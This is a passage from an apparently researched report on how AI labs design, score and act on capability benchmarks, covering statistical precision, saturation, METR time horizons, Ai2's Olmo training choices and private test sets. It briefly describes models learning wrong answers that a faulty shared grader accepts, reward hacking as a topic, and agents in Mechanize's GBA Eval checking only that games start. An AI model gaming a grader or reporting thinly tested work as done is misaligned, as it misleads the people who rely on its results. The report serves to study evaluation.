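Adding tasks improves precision less if they resemble existing ones. MGSM, a maths benchmark, has 2,500 questions, made by translating 250 problems into several languages. A model that can't solve a problem in one language will often fail it in the others too. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error tripled, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 unrelated ones. A team that turns one refund complaint into 50 tasks by changing the names and amounts will have the same problem.

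Repeated attempts at each task reduce the luck in its result, but not the luck in which tasks were chosen. In one of Miller's examples, where the chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from 0 to 100%, two attempts per task reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds. On a set of 198 tasks, increasing the attempts per task from one to ten lowers the detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7. To detect much smaller differences, the lab needs more tasks.

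Labs can find out whether a new checkpoint is better on a particular set of tasks by running each task dozens of times, so the repeats aren't necessarily a waste of money. To claim that the checkpoint is also better on similar tasks outside the set, they need to test it on more tasks.

Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new set, based on an example that aims to detect a 3-point difference and assumes chance doesn't affect individual attempts. The example contains an arithmetic error, and under its assumptions about 730 questions are enough. Allowing for chance, with one pass-or-fail attempt per question, raises the number to about 3,600.

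Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words, until it gives the same answer every time. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering one true-or-false question correctly and a 40% chance on another. At zero temperature it will always get the first right and the second wrong. Repeated runs then agree, but the results vary more from question to question, and in his example this triples the smallest variance the lab could reach. The lab would also be testing the model at a setting its customers may not use.

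Adding tasks can't correct for a change in test conditions either. Lambert reports that GPT-5.2 gained 6 to 15 points on Terminal-Bench 2 when time limits were three to five times longer. He also says that a thorough run of a modern suite of agent tests can cost more than $100,000. At that price, a lab that tested a new checkpoint every day would spend over $36 million a year, so it will probably have to accept a less precise test for daily decisions.

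### Tasks that every candidate passes or fails

A large evaluation set can still provide little evidence about the models a lab wants to compare. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analysed the published results of 134 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The top ten agents all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks, and none of them solved another 51, which left 164 tasks that could help to rank them. The top two agents each solved 396 tasks and differed on only 36, each solving 18 that the other did not.

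Liu and colleagues then compared each pair of neighboring agents among the top thirty. None of the 29 pairs showed a statistically significant difference. Typically, one agent solved just one more task than the other, although the two had different results on 61 tasks.

Removing tasks that every system solves or every system fails saves computing and widens the gaps between scores, but it adds no evidence about which system is better. In the table above, dropping the 450 tasks on which both systems had the same result would change the scores from 81% and 79% to 60% and 40%. The gap would grow from 2 points to 20, but its standard error would grow from 1.4 points to 14. When Liu and colleagues removed the tasks that all or none of the top twenty had solved, the spread of scores among the top thirty grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but there was still no significant difference between any two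 neighbours in the ranking.

Adding more tasks of the same kind would separate the leading agents very slowly, because they mostly solve the same problems. In a typical pair, the better agent solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved, compared with the 77.4% expected if their successes were unrelated. Liu and colleagues estimate that separating a typical pair of leaders would take about 26,000 tasks like the existing ones. About 900 would be enough if the better agent solved 60% of the tasks on which the two differed. A lab therefore gains most from adding tasks that need an ability some candidates have and others lack.

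The lab shouldn't select tasks just because its candidate models disagreed on them in a single run, since many of those disagreements are luck. Choosing tasks that its preferred model wins would decide the comparison in advance. It is safer to choose the type of task first and then test the models on new examples of it.

SWE-bench Verified is still useful for comparing agents whose scores are further apart. Of the 435 pairs in the top thirty, 194 differed significantly, although only 41 did after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The agents were submitted between 2023 and 2025 with one run each, so the results can't show how much their scores would vary between runs. Liu and colleagues suggest reporting groups instead of exact ranks. Their method put the top thirty into groups of eight, twelve and ten, but agents in the same group aren't necessarily equally good.

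### How hard the tasks should be

Tasks separate models best when their difficulty is close to the models' ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, modelled this with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}.$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. The score is 50% when $C$ equals $D$, and the curve flattens when the tasks are much too easy or much too hard for the model.

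With $\alpha = 1$, a one-unit increase in capability raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% only to 98%. Scores near 95% also vary less by chance, which partly offsets the smaller gain, but detecting a small improvement in capability there still takes about five times as many tasks as at 50%.

A set where today's model has a 50% chance of passing each task would measure that model efficiently but would soon be too easy for its successors. Adding harder tasks makes the set less precise now but keeps it useful for longer.

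The curve simplifies by reducing each model's capability to one number. A model can be far ahead of another in mathematics but behind it in writing, so two models with equal scores on a mixed set may do badly on different tasks.

### One success or success every time

The choice between pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (success in all k) can change which agent a lab prefers. Compare an agent that has a 75% chance on every task with one that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and never on the rest:

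| Agent | One attempt | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% chance on every task | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| Always passes 70% of tasks, never the others | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The less consistent agent is better for a programmer who can run three drafts through automatic checks and keep one that works. The more consistent agent is better for a company that handles refunds, since customers with the same problem will get the same treatment, and the company can have staff handle the types of request that the agent always fails. With ten attempts, the less consistent agent has a nearly 100% chance of succeeding at least once (pass@10) and a 6% chance of succeeding every time (pass^10).

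A high pass@k has little practical value if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. The score also depends on settings such as temperature. Lambert notes that raising the temperature can lower a model's score on single attempts but raise its pass@100, because the attempts become more varied. A lab that adjusts its model for one measure may make it worse on the other.

A lab needs many attempts to show that a model is highly reliable. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, it needs about 300 independent attempts with no failures. METR's time horizons are normally based on a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a time horizon at 99% success would require many more tasks, and that those tasks would have to be very short.

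### Weights

Once a lab has scores for several abilities, it may need to combine them to choose a model. Suppose model A scores 80 on coding and 60 on writing, and model B scores 70 and 74:

| Weight on coding / writing | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 70 | 72 |
| 70% / 30% | 74 | 71.2 |

The models are the same in both rows, but the lab would pick B with equal weights and A with the other weights. The two models tie when coding has a weight of about 58%. A lab that is sure coding deserves 70% can therefore choose A, but one that would accept anything from 50% to 65% can't choose yet, because B wins in the lower part of that range and A wins in the upper part.

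A team can also set weights without meaning to. If it pools 400 coding tasks and 100 writing tasks and reports the overall pass rate, coding gets a weight of 80%. A set's effect on the ranking also depends on how much its scores vary. If every candidate scores between 96% and 97% on a safety set, then even with half the total weight, that set adds at most half a point to the difference between two candidates' totals, and the ranking depends mostly on the other sets.

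Small sets can make the total unreliable. If coding has 500 tasks and writing has 50, the difference between A's and B's equally weighted totals has a standard error of about 5 points, treating their results as independent. Model B's 2-point lead would be very weak evidence that it is better, and most of the uncertainty would come from the writing tasks.

Averages also let a strength compensate for a weakness. This is reasonable for coding and writing, but a lab may not want better coding to make up for leaking customers' data. It can instead set a minimum score on tests for such behaviour and compare only the models that reach it.

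Anthropic recommends partial credit when a task has several parts, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. The customer still has no refund, though, so a lab might use partial credit to guide development and full completion to decide whether to release the agent.

Public results hint at labs' priorities. When Ho and colleagues predicted scores from their curve, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for work that combines text with images.

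### Recognising saturation

Many sets stop being useful before models score close to 100%. According to Lambert, most saturate at 90 to 95% because some of the official answers are wrong. He cites a question from Humanity's Last Exam that asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, but scientists predict that oganesson is a chemically reactive solid, and it exists only when they make it, a few atoms at a time.

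Another sign is that new models get nearly the same scores even though people notice differences when using them. Lambert describes how Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 with tiny differences on the main benchmarks. People found the differences that mattered to them by using the models on long tasks. A lab can also track the share of tasks on which its current candidates disagree, and read the remaining failures to see whether the model or the task is at fault.

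Scores on a set can level off because the AI models have stopped improving or because their scores are already near the top. In Ho and colleagues' statistical model, the curve relating ability to score flattens near the top, so a large improvement in ability may add only a point or two. Running the same AI models on a harder set can show which explanation is right.

Sets can go from too hard to too easy quickly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. In 2025, Ho and colleagues ranked Tier 4 among the hard benchmarks, but warned that they were probably overestimating the difficulty of the newest sets because few models had done well on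 them.

A lab can reuse a saturated set for regression testing, and the set can then be much smaller. Suppose the old version of an agent passes 98 of 100 tasks, and the new version fails six of those 98 and also fails the other two. Chance would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time. The same 100 tasks would be far too few to detect a 2-point improvement between two good models. The lab can therefore keep a varied selection of old tasks and spend the money it saves on harder ones.

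### Replacing a set

Changing the tasks can change the apparent rate of progress. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January by adding 73 and removing 15. The number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old suite and 131 days with the new one.

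METR believes the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It could see the effect because it ran some of the same models on both suites, but it re-estimated only 14 of the original 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. A lab should therefore keep its old models and run them on a new set before retiring the old one. Ho and colleagues use the same kind of overlap to put different benchmarks on one scale.

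METR also changed its testing software when it changed its tasks. To isolate the software's effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software. Without this check, METR might have attributed a difference caused by the software to the new tasks.

The larger suite soon became too easy as well. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) reports that METR, where she works, estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, few failures remain to show where its limit lies, so the choice of statistical method matters more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the calculation lowered the estimates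 for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

Longer tasks aren't always harder for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while longer tasks became steadily harder. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A lab that tries to make a set harder by choosing longer tasks should run models on them to check their difficulty.

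By November METR had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon more than triples in the six months a team might need to write a new set. For the set to stay hard for a year after that, its longest tasks would have to be 32 times as long as today's horizon, or about five months of full-time work.

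Measuring human performance on long tasks is expensive. If three experts each spend 27 hours on a task at $100 an hour, the measurement costs $8,100, compared with $150 for a 30-minute task. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest.

Grading also gets harder, because much of the work that models can't yet do well has no automatic test of success. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of METR's open-ended tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish. OpenAI also found that its models did worse on real tasks set by its employees than on METR's original suite. A lab that adds only longer tasks with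 automatic grading may therefore miss the work its models do worst.

The other task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They didn't consider any of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Labs can use models to write code for a new set and to look for faults in it, but they still need people to decide what the set should test.

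## How the chosen tests steer training and release

A test changes a model only when people at the lab act on the score. They use scores to choose training data, pick between checkpoints, write training tasks, allocate computing power and decide when to release. Most of the documented cases again come from Ai2's Olmo models.

### Choosing training data

Ai2 chose Olmo 3's pretraining data by training tiny models on many mixtures and scoring them on its Base Easy suite. Ettinger and colleagues also tried suites that emphasised question answering, mathematics or programming instead. Each time, the resulting mixture favoured the ability that the suite emphasised.

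With the normal suite, the method weighted web pages about science, mathematics and software far above their natural share. Within the code data, it favored Python over Java. The web mixture improved the average score of a 1-billion-parameter model by 0.056 bits per byte, although the model did slightly worse on 13 of the 54 tasks. *Olmix* (2026), a paper on the mixing method, uses the same suite, so a lab that copies the method as published also copies Ai2's priorities. A lab whose tests were mostly in Java would presumably end up with different code data.

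Ai2 wrote some of its midtraining data with particular tests in mind. It had a language model write questions about Wikipedia passages, with requirements based on the instructions that earlier benchmark makers had given their question writers. In a trial run, this data raised the average score on a group of question-answering tests by nearly 2 points. Most of the gain came from three reading-comprehension benchmarks.

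### Choosing checkpoints

Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining twice on the 32-billion-parameter model, with different random seeds, and averaged the parameters of the two resulting models. The merged model scored 2.9 points higher on mathematics than the first run and did better on science questions, so they kept it. Merging brought no similar gain in early experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model, so they used a single run for that model.

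A lab doesn't always keep the checkpoint with the best scores. Ai2 next trained the merged model to handle documents eight times as long as before. Its mathematics average fell from 69.7 to 61.4, but Ai2 accepted the drop because it wanted a model that could read long documents.

### Turning tests into training tasks

IFEval tests whether a model obeys precise instructions that software can check, such as a minimum number of words. For reinforcement learning, Ai2 wrote prompts with up to five such constraints. It sampled the constraints from IFEval and from a training collection that accompanies IFBench, a harder test of the same skill, so the model practised the kinds of constraint that IFEval later tested. A response earned a reward of 1 if it met every constraint and 0 otherwise. The 32-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 80.6 before this stage to 89.0 in the first release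 and 93.8 after a longer run.

Researchers can also turn a new benchmark into training material within months. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether AI agents can do post-training. An agent gets a small base model and ten hours on one powerful chip to raise the model's score on a target benchmark. By November, *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) described a way to produce many such tasks, record agents working on them, and train a model on the recordings. A model trained this way should do better on PostTrainBench, but its score will be weaker evidence that it can do unfamiliar research.

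Lambert expects training and evaluation to increasingly share code. One public hub already offers more than 2,500 environments that can be used for either. Sharing saves work, but it makes faulty graders more dangerous. If a grader marks a wrong answer as correct, the model can learn to give that answer in training, and a test that uses the same grader will also mark it as correct.

### Where staff and computing power go

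A poor score can lead a lab to put more resources into the skill tested. The 32-billion-parameter base model of Olmo 2 averaged 20.5 on programming, while a Qwen model of the same size scored 48.3. For Olmo 3, Ai2 made programming and mathematics the priorities of midtraining, and the programming average rose to 39.7. Ettinger and colleagues don't say that the earlier score was the reason, but it showed obvious room for improvement.

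Resources also go to scores that are easy to raise. Ai2 put slightly more mathematics and instruction-following into its reinforcement learning because training on these had worked best in trials. It removed problems that the smaller model already solved more than 62.5% of the time, and halved the number of certain puzzles that the model found especially hard. Cutting hard puzzles is sensible, because a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, but it means that a model can get less training in an ability because it is very weak at it.

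The longer run that produced Olmo 3.1 used 224 chips for 21 days. That is about 113,000 chip-hours, or $226,000 at Ai2's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Ai2 stopped the run because it had limited computing, though the scores were still rising.

### Deciding when to release

According to Ege Erdil of Mechanize, a lab prepares a model for release once it is satisfied with the model's performance. Labs don't release every small improvement, partly because preparing a model for the public is expensive, and partly because chips work most efficiently when they process requests from many users of the same model together.

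Labs rarely publish performance thresholds for release. The conditions they do publish mostly concern safety. For example, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's knowledge of biological weapons and then released it with its predecessor's safeguards. Such a score may determine what the public can do with a model without changing the model itself. Olmo 3.1 had no obvious threshold, since Ai2 released it after running out of computing power.

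### Sutskever's explanation for weak everyday performance

In November 2025, Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). Sutskever was puzzled that models did so well on hard evaluations when their economic impact lagged far behind. He gave the example of asking a model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second, and when the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first.

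Sutskever offered two explanations for the gap between models' test scores and their performance elsewhere. One, which he called whimsical, is that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded to notice basic things. The other is that evaluations influence what researchers train on. In pretraining, researchers use all the text they can get, but for reinforcement learning they have to decide which tasks to build. Sutskever thinks they take inspiration from evaluations, often without meaning to, because they want good scores on release day. If models also generalise poorly, they will do well on the tests and similar tasks but much less well on others.

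Sutskever compared today's models to a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. A second student practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Patel joked that the real reward hackers are researchers who focus too much on evaluations.

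Sutskever's account of what companies do was partly hearsay, but Ai2's records confirm that at least one developer deliberately designs training around tests. PostTrainBench shows how far a narrow effort can raise one score. In the original experiments, an agent using GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's base model Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of function calling, which requires a model to write exact software commands. Google's finished version scored 67%, but Google was building a general assistant, while the agent was working on a single test. The best agent averaged only 23.2% over all seven target benchmarks, against 51.1% for the developers' finished models.

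Later agents have shown the same unevenness. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model:

| Target benchmark | Trained by an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol | Official finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Creative writing | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average of seven | 36.5 | 44.8 |

The agent trained a separate model for each row, so the first model's score of 93.5 doesn't measure how well that model writes or does arithmetic.

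These results show that people can raise a test score without making a good general model, but not how much of the gap in everyday performance this causes. Training on the problems that Ai2 modelled on MATH raised the score on GSM8K by 13.9 points, slightly more than on MATH, so training inspired by one test can also improve scores on at least a related one. To measure the effect Sutskever describes, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one on tasks inspired by evaluations and one on tasks chosen some other way, and compare them on ordinary work.

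Other causes could produce a similar gap. The tests may not represent real work, and models may fail when a problem changes slightly. Transformer's *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* recommends adding digits to the numbers in a mathematics problem or changing irrelevant details, since such changes may cause a model to fail but hardly affect a person. Tests can also miss rare failures, such as Erdil's example of a user who accidentally pastes a whole document into a password box and freezes the website. If a failure happens once in 1,000 uses, a set of 300 tasks has only about a 26% chance of including it, but a product with a million uses a day will hit it about 1,000 times a day. Economic impact also depends on how quickly companies reorganise their work, so it could lag even if the models were excellent.

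New tests can help separate these explanations. If developers have trained too closely to a benchmark, their models should do worse on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty. If the models are fragile, they should fail when a detail of a task is changed, even on abilities that nobody trained for. If slow adoption is the main cause, models should do well on both the new tasks and the changed ones.

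### Picking the best of twenty variants

A lab can also overestimate a model without writing any training data for a test. Suppose a team scores 20 equally good variants of a model once each on the same set, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The winner is the variant with the highest error, so on average it will look about 1.9 points better than it is. With five variants the gap would be 1.2 points, and with 100 it would be 2.5.

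The team can check the winner on a second set that it hasn't used. Suppose the variants and the old model would all average 70 on the first set and 66 on the second, which is harder. The winner scores about 71.9 on the first set and, on average, 66 on the second. Its score drops by 5.9 points, but 4 of those are due to the harder tasks. The team can see this only if it also runs the old model on both sets. The winner beats the old model by 1.9 points on the first set but, on average, ties with it on the second.

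One check can still mislead, because the second score has its own error. But if the two sets are equally hard and equally noisy, the winner will score lower on the second set than on the first in 20 cases out of 21. The 21 scores differ only by chance, so the new one has a 1 in 21 chance of being the highest.

In practice some variants really are better. The next table shows what happens when the variants' true abilities also vary, again following a normal distribution:

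| Standard deviation of true ability | Winner's apparent lead over the average | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 points | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 point | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 points | 4.2 | 3.3 | 0.8 |

Choosing the winner is still the right decision in every row, since no other variant has a better expected score. But a team that mistakenly believes the size of the winner's lead may pay for an expensive method that adds almost nothing, or accept a loss elsewhere for a gain that doesn't exist.

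When a team picks the best of 20 variants by their scores on one test set, the winner's score partly reflects luck, because some variants happen to suit the tasks in that set. Rerunning the same tasks wouldn't remove that luck, so the team has to check the winner on a second set with different tasks. If the team uses the second set to choose among all 20 variants again, the new winner's score will also partly reflect luck.

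Ai2's held-out benchmarks are this kind of second set. For Olmo 2, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) found that gains on the development tests largely carried over to the held-out ones, and urged all developers to state which tests they held out. The results for Olmo 3 were mostly encouraging too. For the 32-billion-parameter base model, the average on science questions in the development suite fell by 0.8 points from Olmo 2, while the score on a held-out test of broad knowledge rose by 2.8, which is the opposite of what overfitting to the development suite would produce.

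### Why reused tests have held up

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has studied why benchmarks work despite heavy reuse. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." The theory is alarming. If a team fixes $k$ models in advance and tests them all on $n$ tasks, the largest error grows roughly as

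$$\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}}.$$

If a team chooses all its models before seeing any scores, the largest error among the scores grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of models and $n$ is the number of tasks. If the team can use each score to design the next model, the error can grow as fast as $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 1,000 models and 10,000 tasks, the first quantity is about 0.03 and the second is about 0.32.

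In 2015 Hardt and Avrim Blum described a simple attack that exploits this. The attacker submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. About half the sets will score slightly above 50%. The attacker reverses every answer in the others, so that they score above 50% too, then answers each question by majority vote. The combined answers will score about 60%, although the attacker knows nothing about the subject. On new questions the attacker would score 50%.

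In practice, researchers mostly use a score to decide whether a new model beats the current best, which reveals much less about the answers. Hardt and several colleagues also found in 2019 that different image-recognition models tend to make the same mistakes. Testing a thousand similar models therefore creates far fewer chances for a lucky score than testing a thousand unrelated ones.

In image recognition, model rankings have held up better on new data than the scores themselves. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models that did better on the old set generally did better on the new one too. They concluded that the drop came from slightly harder images, not from reuse of the old test set. Hardt and Olawale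 Salaudeen later built ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different. When they trained the main ImageNet model designs on it, the designs ranked in the same order. *The emerging science of benchmarks* (Hardt, 2024) includes the validity of rankings among the results that challenge conventional wisdom.

Hardt thinks language models don't meet an important condition for reliable benchmark rankings. In the ImageNet studies, the competing models learned from the same training data, so the ranking compared their designs. Language models learn from huge collections of web text that differ between developers and that outsiders can't inspect. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he warns that a worse model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test.

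Hardt, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner call this "training on the test task". It includes legitimate practices, such as adding training questions in a benchmark's format, and a search for copied test questions won't detect it. Their 2024 paper proposes giving every model the same relevant training before testing it. When they did this, newer models lost most of their advantage over older ones trained with similar amounts of computing. The method requires access to the models' parameters, or at least permission to train them further, so it is hard to apply to the leading commercial models.

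The results that Ettinger and colleagues report for IFEval and IFBench show how much a comparison can depend on the test:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.4 | 31.3 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Think | 85.5 | 55.1 |
| Olmo 2 32B | 85.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 86.5 | 37.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 93.8 | 68.1 |

The first four models score almost the same on IFEval, but their IFBench scores span 24 points. Some of them may have been trained on IFEval's particular constraints, or IFEval may be too easy to separate them. Olmo's lead on IFBench is also hard to interpret, because Ai2 trained it on the constraints that accompany that benchmark.

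Training on copied test questions doesn't always raise a model's score. Ettinger and colleagues found all of GSM8K in their midtraining sources, but their model did better on GSM8K after they cleaned the data. The makers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same thing, and Ettinger and colleagues cite their explanation that the leaked copies were in a different format from the test. On other benchmarks, including the reading test DROP, the leaked material did raise scores. So a lab can't assume that contamination raised a score, let alone by a particular amount.

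A lab also learns far more from its internal evaluations than a competition entrant learns from a leaderboard. Its staff can see which tasks the model failed, read the transcripts and write training data to target those weaknesses. The reassuring results from public competitions may not apply when developers have this much information.

### Do private sets restrain the leading labs?

One claim in a July 2026 dispute over the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and the benchmark PostTrainBench was that leading labs overfit less to public benchmarks because they have private ones. PostTrainBench's design is public, so a developer can build similar tasks for training. A high score could then come from that practice or from general research skill, and a private set of research tasks in another format could help the developer tell which.

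PostTrainBench scores are also noisy, so arguments over small differences are hard to settle. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 17.1% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Rank and colleagues could run many of the other models only once, including GLM-5, an earlier GLM model, which scored 13.9%.

A lab can use private test sets to catch misleading gains on public ones. If a new training method raises a public coding score by 10 points and a private one by 1, the team has good reason to doubt the method. A lab with paying customers also has a reason to care about the gap, because customers will notice if the product hasn't improved.

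But a lab doesn't have to act on a warning. According to Lambert, the roughly fifty evaluations that labs try to improve on during development include the public ones they report at release. A lab can therefore work on its public and private scores at the same time, and it has a commercial reason to do so, since buyers and journalists can see only the public ones. Private sets may also share the public sets' blind spots, especially if the same people or vendors write both.

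Some older evidence fits the claim. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* describes how researchers from Scale AI tested models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on new problems written to resemble it. Some models, including Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B-Instruct, did better on the original, but the researchers found little sign of this in the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those companies may have had better private tests, but they may also have searched their training data more carefully, or their models may have been strong enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. The study couldn't separate these explanations, and school mathematics is a much easier test than those that matter to labs today.

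Keeping an evaluation set private helps keep its tasks out of training data, but a lab restrains itself by not using a set during development, as Ai2 did with public benchmarks, and then acting on the result.

### Abilities without a test

Ai2 ran an experiment that shows what a lab can lose when its suite has a gap. It tried one midtraining mixture with extra general text and question-answering data but no mathematics, code or reasoning data, and another that left out question-answering and instruction data in favour of mathematics, code and reasoning. It compared both with the mixture it finally used:

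| Mixture | Science questions | Other multiple-choice questions | Open questions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text and question answering | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 35.6 |
| Final mixture | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 31.2 |

When a team improves the abilities it tests, the model can get worse at those it doesn't test. If Ai2 had tested only mathematics and code, it would have chosen the second mixture, which beats the final one by 3.5 points on mathematics and 4.4 on code. The model would have been about 7 points worse on open questions and 8 points worse on the non-science multiple-choice questions, and Ai2 would not have seen this in its test results.

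Untested abilities can also improve, since those close to the tested ones often benefit from the same training. When Ai2 added instruction data and written-out reasoning to an earlier training mixture, scores rose in all six groups of tests, including general knowledge. An untested ability is more at risk if it competes with the tested ones for training data or if software can't grade it.

Mechanize found a similar problem when it asked models to write their own tests. Its GBA Eval gives a model 24 hours to build an emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance games console. The model can compare its work with a perfect emulator at any time, but most models only checked that a game would start. The more sophisticated models, such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, pressed a button to get past the opening menu, but none played the games. Their emulators usually started games well and then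 went wrong during play, because the models had fixed only the bugs their tests could reveal.

Mechanize's engineers also complain that Claude is bad at designing interfaces for other programmers. Erdil thinks the model imitates designs it has seen because it can't anticipate what an interface's users will need. Ease of use is hard to grade automatically. A lab could instead pay programmers to build something with each design and report where they got stuck, but that might take days for every checkpoint, whereas tests for mathematics and code give results within hours.

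## What outsiders can learn from private results

Suppose a lab announces that its new model scored 68% on a private coding set, up from 60% for the old one. The lab's staff can read the problems and the transcripts and rerun the test. Customers, journalists and regulators usually have only the two numbers, which come from a company that wants to sell the model.

### What a reader can't check

Any part of the test could account for some of those eight points:

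| Hidden from the reader | How it can mislead | What the lab could disclose without showing a task |
|---|---|---|
| Task content | The tasks may be faulty, easier than their label suggests, or close to the training data | How many there are, who wrote them and when, and how long they take a skilled person |
| Grader | It may accept bad work or reject good work | Whether code, a model or a person grades, and how often the grader agrees with experts |
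| Harness | The new model may have had better tools or more time | Tools, time limits and computing budget |
| Number of attempts | The lab may count the best of several tries | Attempts per task and how the lab combined them |
| Omitted results | The lab may have published only the sets or variants that did well | How many it tested, with every score |
| Changes to the set | The two models may have faced different tasks | How many tasks it added or removed, and both models' scores on both versions |

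Small choices in how a lab scores a test can change the result substantially. If a model passes 300 of 500 tasks, and the lab then removes 50 faulty tasks that the model failed, its score rises from 60% to 66.7% without the model improving. A model with a 40% chance of passing each task on a single attempt scores about 78% if the lab counts the best of three attempts.

Omitted results are harder to notice, because every published number may be correct. Suppose a lab compares its model with an equally good rival on ten private sets, and chance moves each difference by about 2.5 points. On average, the most favourable set will show a lead of nearly 4 points. If the lab publishes only that result, its model will look better than the rival even though the reported scores are accurate.

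A lab could publish almost everything in the last column without revealing its tasks. The main exception is a full list of sets, which would show competitors what the lab is working on. The lab could still report that it ran ten coding sets and give all ten scores without describing the sets.

Private scores can still be useful without these details. If a lab kept the settings the same, comparing two of its own models is more informative than comparing one with a rival's, because the lab may know much better how to get good work out of its own models. Results unfavorable to the lab are also easier to believe. When OpenAI published GDPval with an Anthropic model in first place, readers had little reason to suspect OpenAI of choosing tasks that favored its own models.

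### Who had the answers to FrontierMath?

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, when no other model had solved more than about 2%. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was paying for the work. Epoch AI said that its contract had stopped it from disclosing the arrangement until around the o3 launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

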